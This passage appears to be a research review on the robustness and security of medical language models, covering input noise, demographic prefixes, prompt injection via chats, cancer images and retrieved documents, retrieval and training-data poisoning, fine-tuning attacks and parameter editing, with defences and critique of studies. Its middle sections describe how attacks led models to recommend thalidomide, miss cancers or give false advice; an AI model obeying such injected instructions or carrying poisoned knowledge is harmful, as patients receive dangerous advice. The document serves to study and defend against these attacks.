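Misspellings greatly reduced the performance of BERT-type models, and LLMs seem to be less affected. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi and co-workers (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older BERT-type model, on text with typing errors, deleted words, or words replaced by others that sound alike. The main text doesn't give version numbers for GPT or Llama, so the results can't be tied to a model generation.

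The score stayed within 5% of the original or rose in 151 (56%) of 270 combinations of model, task, measure and alteration. It fell by between 5% and 50% in 104 combinations and by more than half in 15. These largest drops have little to do with medicine, since 12 of the 15 occurred when models judged the sentiment of tweets and none when they answered questions about medical notes. Deleting words lowered scores the most, but the heaviest version removed half the words, which might have left a human reader unable to answer too.

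Some of the improvements are equally doubtful. One abstract, officially labelled as digestive system disease, began "Carcinoma of the gallbladder". An LLM classified it as a tumour, which was defensible but counted as an error. When the researchers altered key words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the official label. The score went up because the alteration had weakened the evidence for the tumour label.

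### Languages other than English

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages with 28,800 items based on official US health information and its professional translations. One test added a risk factor, such as a family history of a disease, to a case and then told the model to disregard it, so the answer should stay the same. The score measures how similar in meaning the model's answers were before and after the change, with 1 meaning identical. The low-resource languages, for which little digital text exists, were Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

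| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.749 | 0.680 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.724 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.540 |

Every model was less consistent in the low-resource languages, by about 0.03 to 0.04 for the two commercial models and 0.11 for the two smallest. The score measures stability, not correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake does well. It also has no natural zero point, because a model would rarely give identical answers even to exactly the same question.

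Another test used misspelled medical terms, mixed languages, confusing abbreviations and irrelevant text. Small models performed worst. The paper gives conflicting findings on medical models, reporting that they performed well under this kind of noise but later concluding that they struggle with robustness.

### Are medical models more robust than general ones?

Medical training has no consistent effect on a model's robustness. In the clearest recent comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of 150 MedQA questions, using six combinations of race and sex, and recorded how often the answer changed.

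| Model | Type | Accuracy on original questions | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 87.1% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | General | 82.9% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | General | 81.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | General | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The two medical models are at opposite ends of the table. Stability is much more closely related to accuracy than to medical training, and chance could explain part of the link with accuracy. A weaker model is unsure of more questions, so more of its answers change between runs regardless of wording. Purkayastha and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which allows this variation. They asked each original question ten times but do not report how often the answer changed without a prefix.

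The prefixes also produced some nonsense, including a white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The six rates average 36%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 20.3%, so the percentages are uncertain and their ranking is more useful.

Older tests are just as mixed. When Xian, Lee and colleagues made one attempt at substituting a similar disease name, Palmyra-Med was more sensitive than the general models on MedQA but less sensitive on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical examinations. MedAlpaca was less sensitive than the general models on both sets. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) found that both medical and general models were fragile when MedMCQA questions were reworded, but the models it tested included some as old as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT.

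Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from differences in model size and age. Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison between MedGemma and Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. Both models' scores fell by more than 35% when they were told that several options could be correct, so medical training did not protect MedGemma from a simple change of instructions. In a separate test with questions chosen to provoke false statements, however, MedGemma made fewer errors than Gemma 3 in every category.

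### Are newer models more robust than older ones?

Differences in flip rates across studies probably have far more to do with the attack rules than with the models, so they aren't good evidence that models are getting worse. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, kept most of its accuracy after five MedFuzz attempts, while nearly all the models in the later red-teaming study, most of them newer, failed on most questions. But the MedFuzz attacker had to leave the correct answer unchanged, and the red-teaming attacker could invert the question.

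In the red-teaming study, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason in steps before answering, lasted longest before failing on MedQA. But on HealthBench, o3, another reasoning model, had the highest initial score and was no more robust than the other five models.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, from June 2026, tested a later generation of models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max) under several kinds of "narrative stress". All four had a flip rate of 5.1% when judging which problem was more urgent. When recognising contradictions, the rate was 5.9% for DeepSeek, 10.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15.0% for Qwen3-Max and substantially higher for GPT-5. In 5 of 40 cases, GPT-5 was the only model to abandon a correct judgement.

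With 40 cases, each changed answer is worth about 2.5 points, so the gaps between the other three models amount to only a few cases. The rates are far below 94%, but that figure came from an attacker with five attempts, while this test used fixed alterations, so the difference is not evidence that robustness has improved since 2025. GPT-5's result suggests that a newer, more capable model can still be the least stable on a particular kind of change. OpenAI had already introduced a successor, GPT-5.4, in March 2026, so this test covers an earlier generation than the one in use at the end of the year.

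## What happens when instructions, documents or training data are manipulated?

An attacker can make an LLM give bad medical advice by controlling the instructions it receives, the documents the software looks up, or the text it was trained on. These attacks, known as prompt injection and data poisoning, work without changing the patient's data or the wording of the question.

### Hidden instructions in a conversation

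In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated patients asking a chatbot for treatment advice while malicious software secretly added instructions to their messages. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular substance. The least harmful recommendation, red ginseng for high blood pressure, could delay proper treatment. One of the most harmful was to take thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, when the drug causes severe birth defects. For the most dangerous recommendations, the hidden text included invented evidence, such as fake guidelines.

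Each conversation had six turns. The software added its instructions at the third turn, and the researchers checked the model's recommendation at the fourth. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked at the sixth turn whether the model still gave the bad advice. They ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, and repeated all the conversations without the attack.

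| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without the attack, the models gave unsafe advice at turn 4 in only 4 of 108 conversations. At turn 6, however, 10 of 36 opioid conversations contained mildly inappropriate advice even without the attack, compared with 18 of 36 under attack. The attack therefore accounts for only part of the lasting bad advice on opioids.

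The models were no better at resisting the more dangerous requests. The paper reports attack success rates of 91.7% for "extremely high" harm and 93.3% for "high" harm, but the two figures appear to be swapped. It lists five scenarios in the extreme category, which makes 45 conversations, and 93.3% is 42 out of 45. The only consistent refusal came from Claude 3 Haiku, which rejected thalidomide all three times.

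The researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time adding the instructions to the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in five out of five runs on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corrected itself in the fifth. None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the difference from the controls is far too large to be due to chance. All three models now have successors, and the study did not test any defences.

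This attacker needs control of something between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension. That control would also let them rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, which a more robust model would not prevent. Hidden instructions help an attacker more when they arrive in a file that a hospital accepts from outside.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

Hospitals routinely receive scans from other clinics. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether words written on such an image could make a vision-language model miss a cancer. They asked each model to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, tissue slides and photographs of melanomas. The attack was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placed in the text prompt, on the image itself or on the image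 before it, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. Unlike the pixel attacks on vision-language models, this method requires no calculation, because the model reads the words.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint letters worked about as well as clear ones against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus had a miss rate of 69% with clear letters and 14% with faint ones. The 14% is below its miss rate with no attack, so the model probably could not read the faint letters. Models that read faint text better may be easier to attack in this way.

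Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences. They told the model to answer ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation, and combined the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. All four models date from 2024, so the failure of these defences is weak evidence about current models.

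### Instructions in retrieved documents

Many medical chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, and passes the best matches to the model along with the user's question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to influence the answers other people receive. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) describes this as often a more pressing risk for tools already in use than poisoned training data.

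Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 open models with malicious instructions either in the user's question or in an accompanying document. An LLM judge rated the harm in each response from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted 3 or more as severe. They also tried four defences:

- **Stricter system instructions** told the model to give the developer's instructions priority over retrieved text.
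- **A question filter** used a small LLM to remove suspicious commands from the user's message.
- **A document filter** did the same for retrieved text.
- **A combined filter** cleaned both, and adjusted how strictly it cleaned documents to how suspicious the question looked.

The table shows how often four of the models gave severely harmful responses, first with no defence and then with the defence that worked best for each model.

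| Model | Attack in question: no defence | Attack in question: best defence | Attack in document: no defence | Attack in document: best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.7% | 50.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 68.7% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.2% | 64.2% | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 94.0% | 89.6% | 53.1% | 37.5% |

Whichever defence was used, the rate of severe harm from attacks placed in the question stayed at or above 50.7% on all 13 models. The combined filter also raised the share of harmless questions that Meditron 70B refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. On one small medical model, the document filter increased the rate of severe harm under document attacks from 64.1% to 75.0%.

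These percentages are based on few cases. They are consistent with a test of 67 attacks in questions and 64 in documents, so the best defence for Qwen reduced the number of document attacks that caused severe harm from five to one.

The judge was also unreliable. It gave unreadable output for about 2,300 of its 8,515 ratings (27.2%), and the researchers counted each of these as unsafe. Document attacks produced only about 1,090 severe ratings in total, so at least 1,200 of the unreadable ratings must have come from attacks in questions, where they make up more than a quarter of the results. The two kinds of attack also started from different sets of questions. Document attacks may therefore be closer in severity to attacks in questions than the table suggests.

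### False information in retrieved documents

A document can mislead a model without containing any instructions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked six models 49 health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. They gave the models one accurate, misleading or deliberately false document at a time. On the 27 questions that were not about COVID-19, GPT-5 answered about 82% correctly with no document and 99% with an accurate one. False documents made the models much less accurate, and the most damaging were those an LLM wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

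The user's assumptions also affected accuracy. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of questions correctly when the wording was neutral, but only 66.7% when it assumed the wrong answer. An accurate document raised the second figure to 93.0%.

Amirshahi and colleagues found a partial safeguard in further tests on GPT-4.1, though they did not test a filter. Accurate documents could preserve the model's robustness when they appeared alongside false ones. This is a reason to retrieve several sources for each question, but doing so would help less if an attacker had planted several false documents on the same subject.

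*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on systems that look up similar earlier cases, each consisting of an image and a text. Because the attacker didn't know which patients' images users would submit, the researchers altered 40 images, by at most 16/255 per pixel, so that the search software would treat them as typical of the collection and retrieve them often.

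They also rewrote the accompanying texts to include plausible errors, such as a lower severity or a disease that looks similar on the scan, because models tend to correct obvious medical errors. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each collection and reduced performance by 8.78% on average across five models, including GPT-5.

The attack had a large effect on the cases it reached, but averaging over all cases obscures this. GPT-4o's score for classifying tissue images fell from 93% to 78% or 71%, depending on the search software. On the cases for which the software had retrieved a poisoned entry, it scored 0%, which on this scale is equivalent to guessing. However, the system retrieved only one entry per case, so no accurate entry could offset the false one.

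Yang and colleagues tried to remove the poisoned entries by filtering out unusual images, unusual texts, and images that did not match their texts. The software retrieved poisoned entries about as often as before. The filters look for material that stands out, but the attack had made the poisoned entries look typical.

Goh and colleagues recommend several independent safeguards for systems in use: access control, input screening, limits on what the model may do, and human approval for important actions such as changing a patient's record. The proposal is untested, but the last two safeguards would limit the damage even if the model followed a malicious instruction.

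### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Alber and colleagues studied this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Goh and colleagues, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words), or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful text. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens of misinformation, which an attacker could post online and wait for developers to collect.

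Because standard benchmarks can miss such poisoning, developers need other safeguards. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes a defence that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The technology site Hackster reports in *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* that this defence could catch about 90% of the harmful content. The knowledge graph also needs protection. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether malicious LLM-written text could corrupt graphs built from the medical literature.

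*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examined a later stage of training. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise hospital notes from MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these summaries paired with harmful answers, then tested them on 200 others. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on normal answers and also gave the original models malicious instructions. The results for GPT-4o were:

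| Version of GPT-4o | Recommended COVID-19 vaccine | Recommended dangerous drug combination | Recommended MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| Original with malicious instructions | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| Fine-tuned on normal answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |

Testing on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, would not have revealed the damage, since the version trained to recommend the drug combination scored 80.2% and its clean counterpart scored 80.8%.

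The malicious instructions in this study were in the part of the prompt that a developer normally controls. GPT-4o was therefore following instructions from a source it was designed to follow, which is different from treating text in a patient's document as a command. PMC-Llama, a small medical model, recommended the drug combination in only 11.4% of cases when given the same instructions. The researchers attribute this to the model following instructions poorly, so a low attack success rate does not always mean that a model is safe.

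The attack also needed many poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, its effect levelled off only when about 75% of the training examples were harmful. This is consistent with the 0.001% figure, because Alber and colleagues looked for an increase in harmful text, whereas this attack aimed to change the advice given to nearly every patient.

The defences had mixed results:

- **Rewording the input** with GPT-4o reduced the fine-tuning attack's success by an average of 43 points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker had also trained on reworded inputs, the reduction shrank to 10 points on GPT-4o and disappeared on Llama.
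- **Shrinking the largest changes** that fine-tuning had made to Llama's parameters reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on tasks where the attack was stronger.
- **Asking GPT-4 to separate** harmful answers from normal ones gave an accuracy below 1%. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so this figure probably covers only the harmful answers, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted as normal.

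### Poisoning a model trained on hospital notes

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked BioGPT, a small biomedical model based on GPT-2. They first fine-tuned it on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They then poisoned it with a separate set of questions and answers, in which GPT-3.5 had worked a chosen drug or procedure into each answer. When asked how to treat diarrhoea in a breast cancer patient, one poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of loperamide.

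Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures can hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones, but their figures only partly support this. The poisoned answers were about as fluent as the clean ones, but their overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73. A second attack, which edited the model's parameters directly, lowered the overlap to 0.31 and sometimes produced incoherent text. The study did not test any defences.

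Parameter editing can be more precise than that. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads such a model may not be able to repair it with more training. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived the usual safety training, and they recommend that hospitals check where a model came from and who has modified it.

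### Does this work narrow the gap with imaging?

These studies add substantially to security research on medical language models, but most of them examine a different problem from the early imaging work, which tested small changes to a patient's scan. The closest equivalent for text is a small change to the patient's note. A model that ignored every hidden instruction could still assign the wrong diagnosis code because of a typing error, and a filter that removes commands from documents would not correct that error.

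Prompt injection also avoids much of the difficulty of label preservation. The added instruction usually adds no information about the patient, so the correct answer stays the same. For example, thalidomide is dangerous in pregnancy regardless of the hidden text. Clinicians also don't have to check whether a swapped synonym has changed the diagnosis. This may be one reason why this research grew quickly once LLMs were available. False documents are a harder case, because a doctor relying only on a forged guideline might make the same mistake as the model.

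In some newer systems, attacks on images and attacks on text are hard to separate. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a method from imaging research to a system whose output is text. The attack added faint noise to a patient's chest X-ray, which made the system's document search retrieve texts that supported a false diagnosis, and the model then repeated that diagnosis. With suitable settings, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and it remained effective against four defences that compress, resize or clean the image. The two models that wrote the answers were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

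None of this work fills the original gap in research on clinical notes. The fine-tuning study shortened its notes with GPT-4 but did not alter them to cause errors, and Das and colleagues used their notes as ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues rewrote medical reports, but those reports described earlier patients and served only as reference material.

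## Do failures in these tests show a risk to patients?

Balendran and colleagues doubt that adversarial examples matter much in everyday care, because the people who make them are usually developing or validating a model. They say these inputs are "not encountered in real clinical settings". If they are right, it may not matter much that testing of biomedical language models has lagged behind medical imaging, and hospitals should worry more about typing errors and patients unlike those in the training data.

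Medical text already contains mistakes. Medical Economics (2025), a trade publication, notes that a typing error, a misheard symptom or an outdated line copied from an earlier note could mislead a model as a planted falsehood does. This is mainly a reason to test natural robustness, because an attack's success rate overstates the harm from careless typing. Hurried staff don't pick the most damaging place for a typing error, and Raja and Tuwani found that random errors did far less harm than targeted ones.

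Another reply is that people can profit by fraudulently altering notes and billing codes. This gives them a reason to attack a model that assigns billing codes, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

A third reply is that worst-case tests can reveal a model's reliance on superficial cues, which may also cause errors in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Fatehi and colleagues' cancer classifier, for example, made many more errors when they added the word "breast" to reports. That edit is artificial, but a genuine report on a lung tumour might mention the patient's earlier breast cancer.

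The objection also applies less to LLMs than to older models. Balendran and colleagues searched for studies in March 2023, when most medical models received their input from hospital staff or equipment. Members of the public now type questions directly into chatbots, and anyone who can send a hospital a document could hide an instruction in it.

### How many tests resemble clinical practice?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, examined how closely robustness tests of medical LLMs resemble real clinical use. (This is a different group from the Chang and colleagues who surveyed security research.) Their search covered January 2023 to 23 September 2025 and found 5,331 articles, excluding duplicates. Two physicians screened the titles and abstracts, read 75 articles in full and kept 33. Of these, none were from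 2023, six were from 2024 and 27 (82%) were from 2025.

The physicians rated a test as plausible if a practising clinician could ask the question, or give the model the task, during routine communication or record-keeping. The information could be incomplete or wrong, because real notes often are. The physicians judged the purpose and form of the input. For example, they accepted a false statement that could come from a patient's faulty memory, but not an instruction to defend a known falsehood.

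By this standard, 11 studies (33%) were plausible, three were mixed and 19 were implausible. The physicians gave three reasons for rating a study implausible:

| Reason | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive the model | 15 | Asking it to explain why a wrong answer is correct |
| Input that does not occur in clinical work | 3 | Replacing important medical terms with a placeholder |
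| Change to a basic fact about the patient | 1 | Swapping the patient's gender |

Sixteen studies (49%) used misleading prompts, which add confusing, incomplete or contradictory information to a believable case. Thirteen (39%) used adversarial prompts, designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Some used both. Two removed parts of the prompt. Others varied the clinical context; the paper gives their share as 12%, but its table lists five, or 15%.

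In the same table, physicians rated eight of the 16 studies with misleading prompts as plausible, but only one of the 13 with adversarial prompts. The adversarial count is low largely by definition, because the physicians treated adversarial intent as a reason to rate a study implausible. The 33% is therefore a fair description of how often researchers imitate routine care, but it doesn't show whether attacks are a realistic danger.

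The implausible group includes MedFuzz, the dynamic red-teaming study, and two studies of prompt injection, by Clusmann and colleagues and by Lee, Jun and colleagues. Someone outside the hospital might have a reason to hide an instruction in a cancer scan, although a clinician would not. That person would not need to follow any clinical routine. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues agree that stress tests are essential for finding technical failures, and recommend using them alongside tests of routine conditions.

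Some ratings are debatable. One study examined whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice, and the physicians classed the small talk as intentional misrepresentation, although it is common in consultations. The physicians acknowledge that their ratings are partly subjective and that their three categories are only a first attempt.

Experts in the subject being tested took part in 19 of the 33 studies (58%). Five of the other 14 involved a medical student or specialists from other fields. The tests were plausible in eight of the 19 studies with matching experts, compared with three of the 14 without. Involving the right expert may help, but it did not ensure that the tests were plausible.

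Nearly all the studies tested a model's response to a single prompt, whereas clinicians revise a diagnosis as new information arrives. The review also left out tools that only summarise information, so it has no evidence on one of the most obvious uses of LLMs in hospitals. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the existing tests are not enough to judge how clinical decision-support systems would perform in use.

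### Invented diseases and false advice

One of the studies rated implausible shows that an attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease. Physicians checked the cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "renal stormblood rebound echo" as one example of an invented detail. The researchers counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the detail as though it were real.

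They tested six LLMs with ordinary settings, with a warning that the information might be inaccurate, and at a temperature of 0. This produced 5,400 responses:

| Models | Hallucinations without the warning | Hallucinations with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best model | 53% | 23% |

Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, and short cases caused slightly more hallucinations than long ones. The paper gives a range of hallucination rates from 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but this range can't include the results with the warning, since GPT-4o's rate with it was 23%.

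In *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work, Omar says that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental". The experiment supports only the claim about intentional errors, because the researchers invented every false detail on purpose. An accidental error in a note is more likely to be the name of a real but incorrect drug or disease, and models might handle that better or worse than a disease that does not exist. The hallucination rate also did not measure whether models recommended harmful treatments, which is different from elaborating on an imaginary test.

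Omar and other colleagues later ran a study that came closer to clinical practice. They took real hospital discharge notes from MIMIC and added one false recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

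Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports on a study in which false claims fooled language models more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine leading models and more than a million prompts, but a commentary carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

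This experiment does more than the prompt-injection studies to narrow the gap in research on clinical notes, because the researchers altered real notes and tested how the models responded. The false advice needed no hidden command, and a tired doctor or a faulty template could have introduced it. However, the researchers chose and inserted each error, so the results can't show how often a model would encounter one in practice.

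### Capital letters, extra spaces and dramatic language

Patients' messages vary in many ways that should not affect their treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle such variation. They used 61 questions from synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, which makes 208, though elsewhere the paper gives a total of 225. They altered the messages in nine ways and gave them to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

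The researchers recorded whether each model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. They also repeatedly gave the models the unaltered messages to measure how often the advice changed by chance. For advice on managing at home, the table shows the increase over that chance rate in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change towards managing at home | Wrong change towards managing at home |
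|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The researchers judged the last column against clinicians' answers, which they had for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones. All the increases are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors.

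Dramatic language had the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages, and a more dramatic description may make a symptom sound worse, which could reasonably change a clinician's advice too. Capital letters and extra spaces had smaller effects, but these are easier to interpret because the changes add no information about the patient's illness.

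Advice not to see a clinician also became more common, and most of the changes affected women more than men. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the errors that reduced care. Those improvements would not help a patient whom the model wrongly told to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that their results show instability, and that a particular change of wording will not reliably push advice in one direction.

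In a second experiment, they tested diagnosis on about 1,300 clinical cases, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in conversations with several turns and by 7.5 points when the model received the written case all at once. These figures are almost the same, although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation. Every kind of change lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether it swapped the patient's gender or only removed capital letters. Such similar losses from such different changes are surprising, and something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

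Llama 3 8B also classified the advice in the first experiment, so some apparent changes in the advice may be classification errors. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

The wording of the task can also affect a model's answers. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) gave three small models six invented emergency cases, each developing over three stages. Twenty variants of the prompt changed features such as politeness, urgency and length, but not the clinical facts. At the last stage, the model's first choice of action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and general instructions.

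The actions included oxygen, antibiotics and transfer to intensive care. Several of these may be appropriate at once, so changing which one comes first is not necessarily dangerous. Some of the differences might also have occurred if the model had received the same prompt twice. Harada did not assess whether the choices were correct and states that the results are not evidence about patient safety.

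### Deriving tests from a product's intended use

Xian and colleagues propose choosing tests according to the job a product will do. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness tests. For another 33.3%, developers reported consistent performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how those datasets differ. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from other institutions.

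Xian and colleagues instead propose a robustness specification, a list of the situations in which a particular product must keep working. For each situation, developers identify what could degrade the input and which aspect of performance they need to protect, then write a few measurable tests. The specification for a chatbot that sells non-prescription medicines includes missing patient information, drug interactions, typing errors and questions about drugs that don't exist. The chatbot should also refuse requests for prescription drugs.

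The same approach could work for a tool that summarises hospital discharge notes for family doctors. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, warns that such tools may amplify errors already in the records. The doctor needs to know the diagnosis, current drugs, allergies and follow-up plan, so the main measure could be the share of summaries in which any of these is wrong or missing. The following specification is hypothetical:

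| Situation | Alteration to the note | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried typing | Misspell "warfarin" as "warafrin" | List warfarin |
| Outdated text | Copy a discontinued drug from an earlier note | List only the current drugs |
| Conflicting doses | Give 5 mg in one section and 50 mg in another | Report the conflict |
| Missing information | Delete the follow-up date | State that the date is missing |
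| False advice | Add the recommendation to drink cold milk | Flag it for the doctor |
| Malicious document | Hide an instruction in an attached letter | Ignore the instruction |

Clinicians would check that each alteration leaves the required result clear. Developers would run the unaltered notes several times to find the normal error rate. For the malicious document, they could have a tester search for the most damaging wording, as a real attacker would. For typing errors, they should use a realistic sample of mistakes.

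Test scores alone don't show the risk to patients, which also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes a serious error in 2% of unaltered notes, 3% of notes with typos and 25% of notes with conflicting doses. If half of all notes contain typos, these would cause 5 extra serious errors per 1,000 notes (0.5 × 1%). If only 1% of notes contain conflicting doses, these would cause about 2.3 (0.01 × 23%). Typos would therefore cause more serious errors overall, even though conflicting doses raise the error rate more.

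If the family doctor notices 80% of both kinds of error, they will miss 1 error from typing and about 0.5 from conflicting doses per 1,000 notes. Some of those errors will not harm the patient. A hospital could estimate these quantities by checking a sample of its own notes and observing how doctors use the summaries. None of the experiments described above measured them.

This calculation doesn't work as well for attacks, because attackers choose how often to try and can repeat whatever succeeds. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited may therefore deserve attention if an attack would take little effort and cause severe harm.

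### Evidence from systems in use

None of the studies discussed here documents a real attack on a medical text system in use, or a patient harmed by such an attack. They tested models with exam questions, simulated patients or stored records and were not designed to find incidents, so the absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

One recent test examined a product that the public was already using. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026 and gives advice on how urgently to seek care. The researchers found that it might fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and that its safeguards for people at risk of suicide had serious problems. These findings make the danger of bad advice more concrete, but the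 evaluation did not report injuries or deliberate attacks.

Real incidents could be hard to recognise. A doctor who sees a wrong drug in a summary may correct it without finding out whether the cause was a typing error, a false document or the model. Many text tools also fall outside FDA device review, so their failures may never appear in the agency's reports on devices. Xian and colleagues recommend linking robustness specifications to incident reporting, so that users can report which known type of failure occurred. A report on the discharge tool would need to include the original note as well as the faulty summary, because investigators could not tell from the summary alone what had misled the model.
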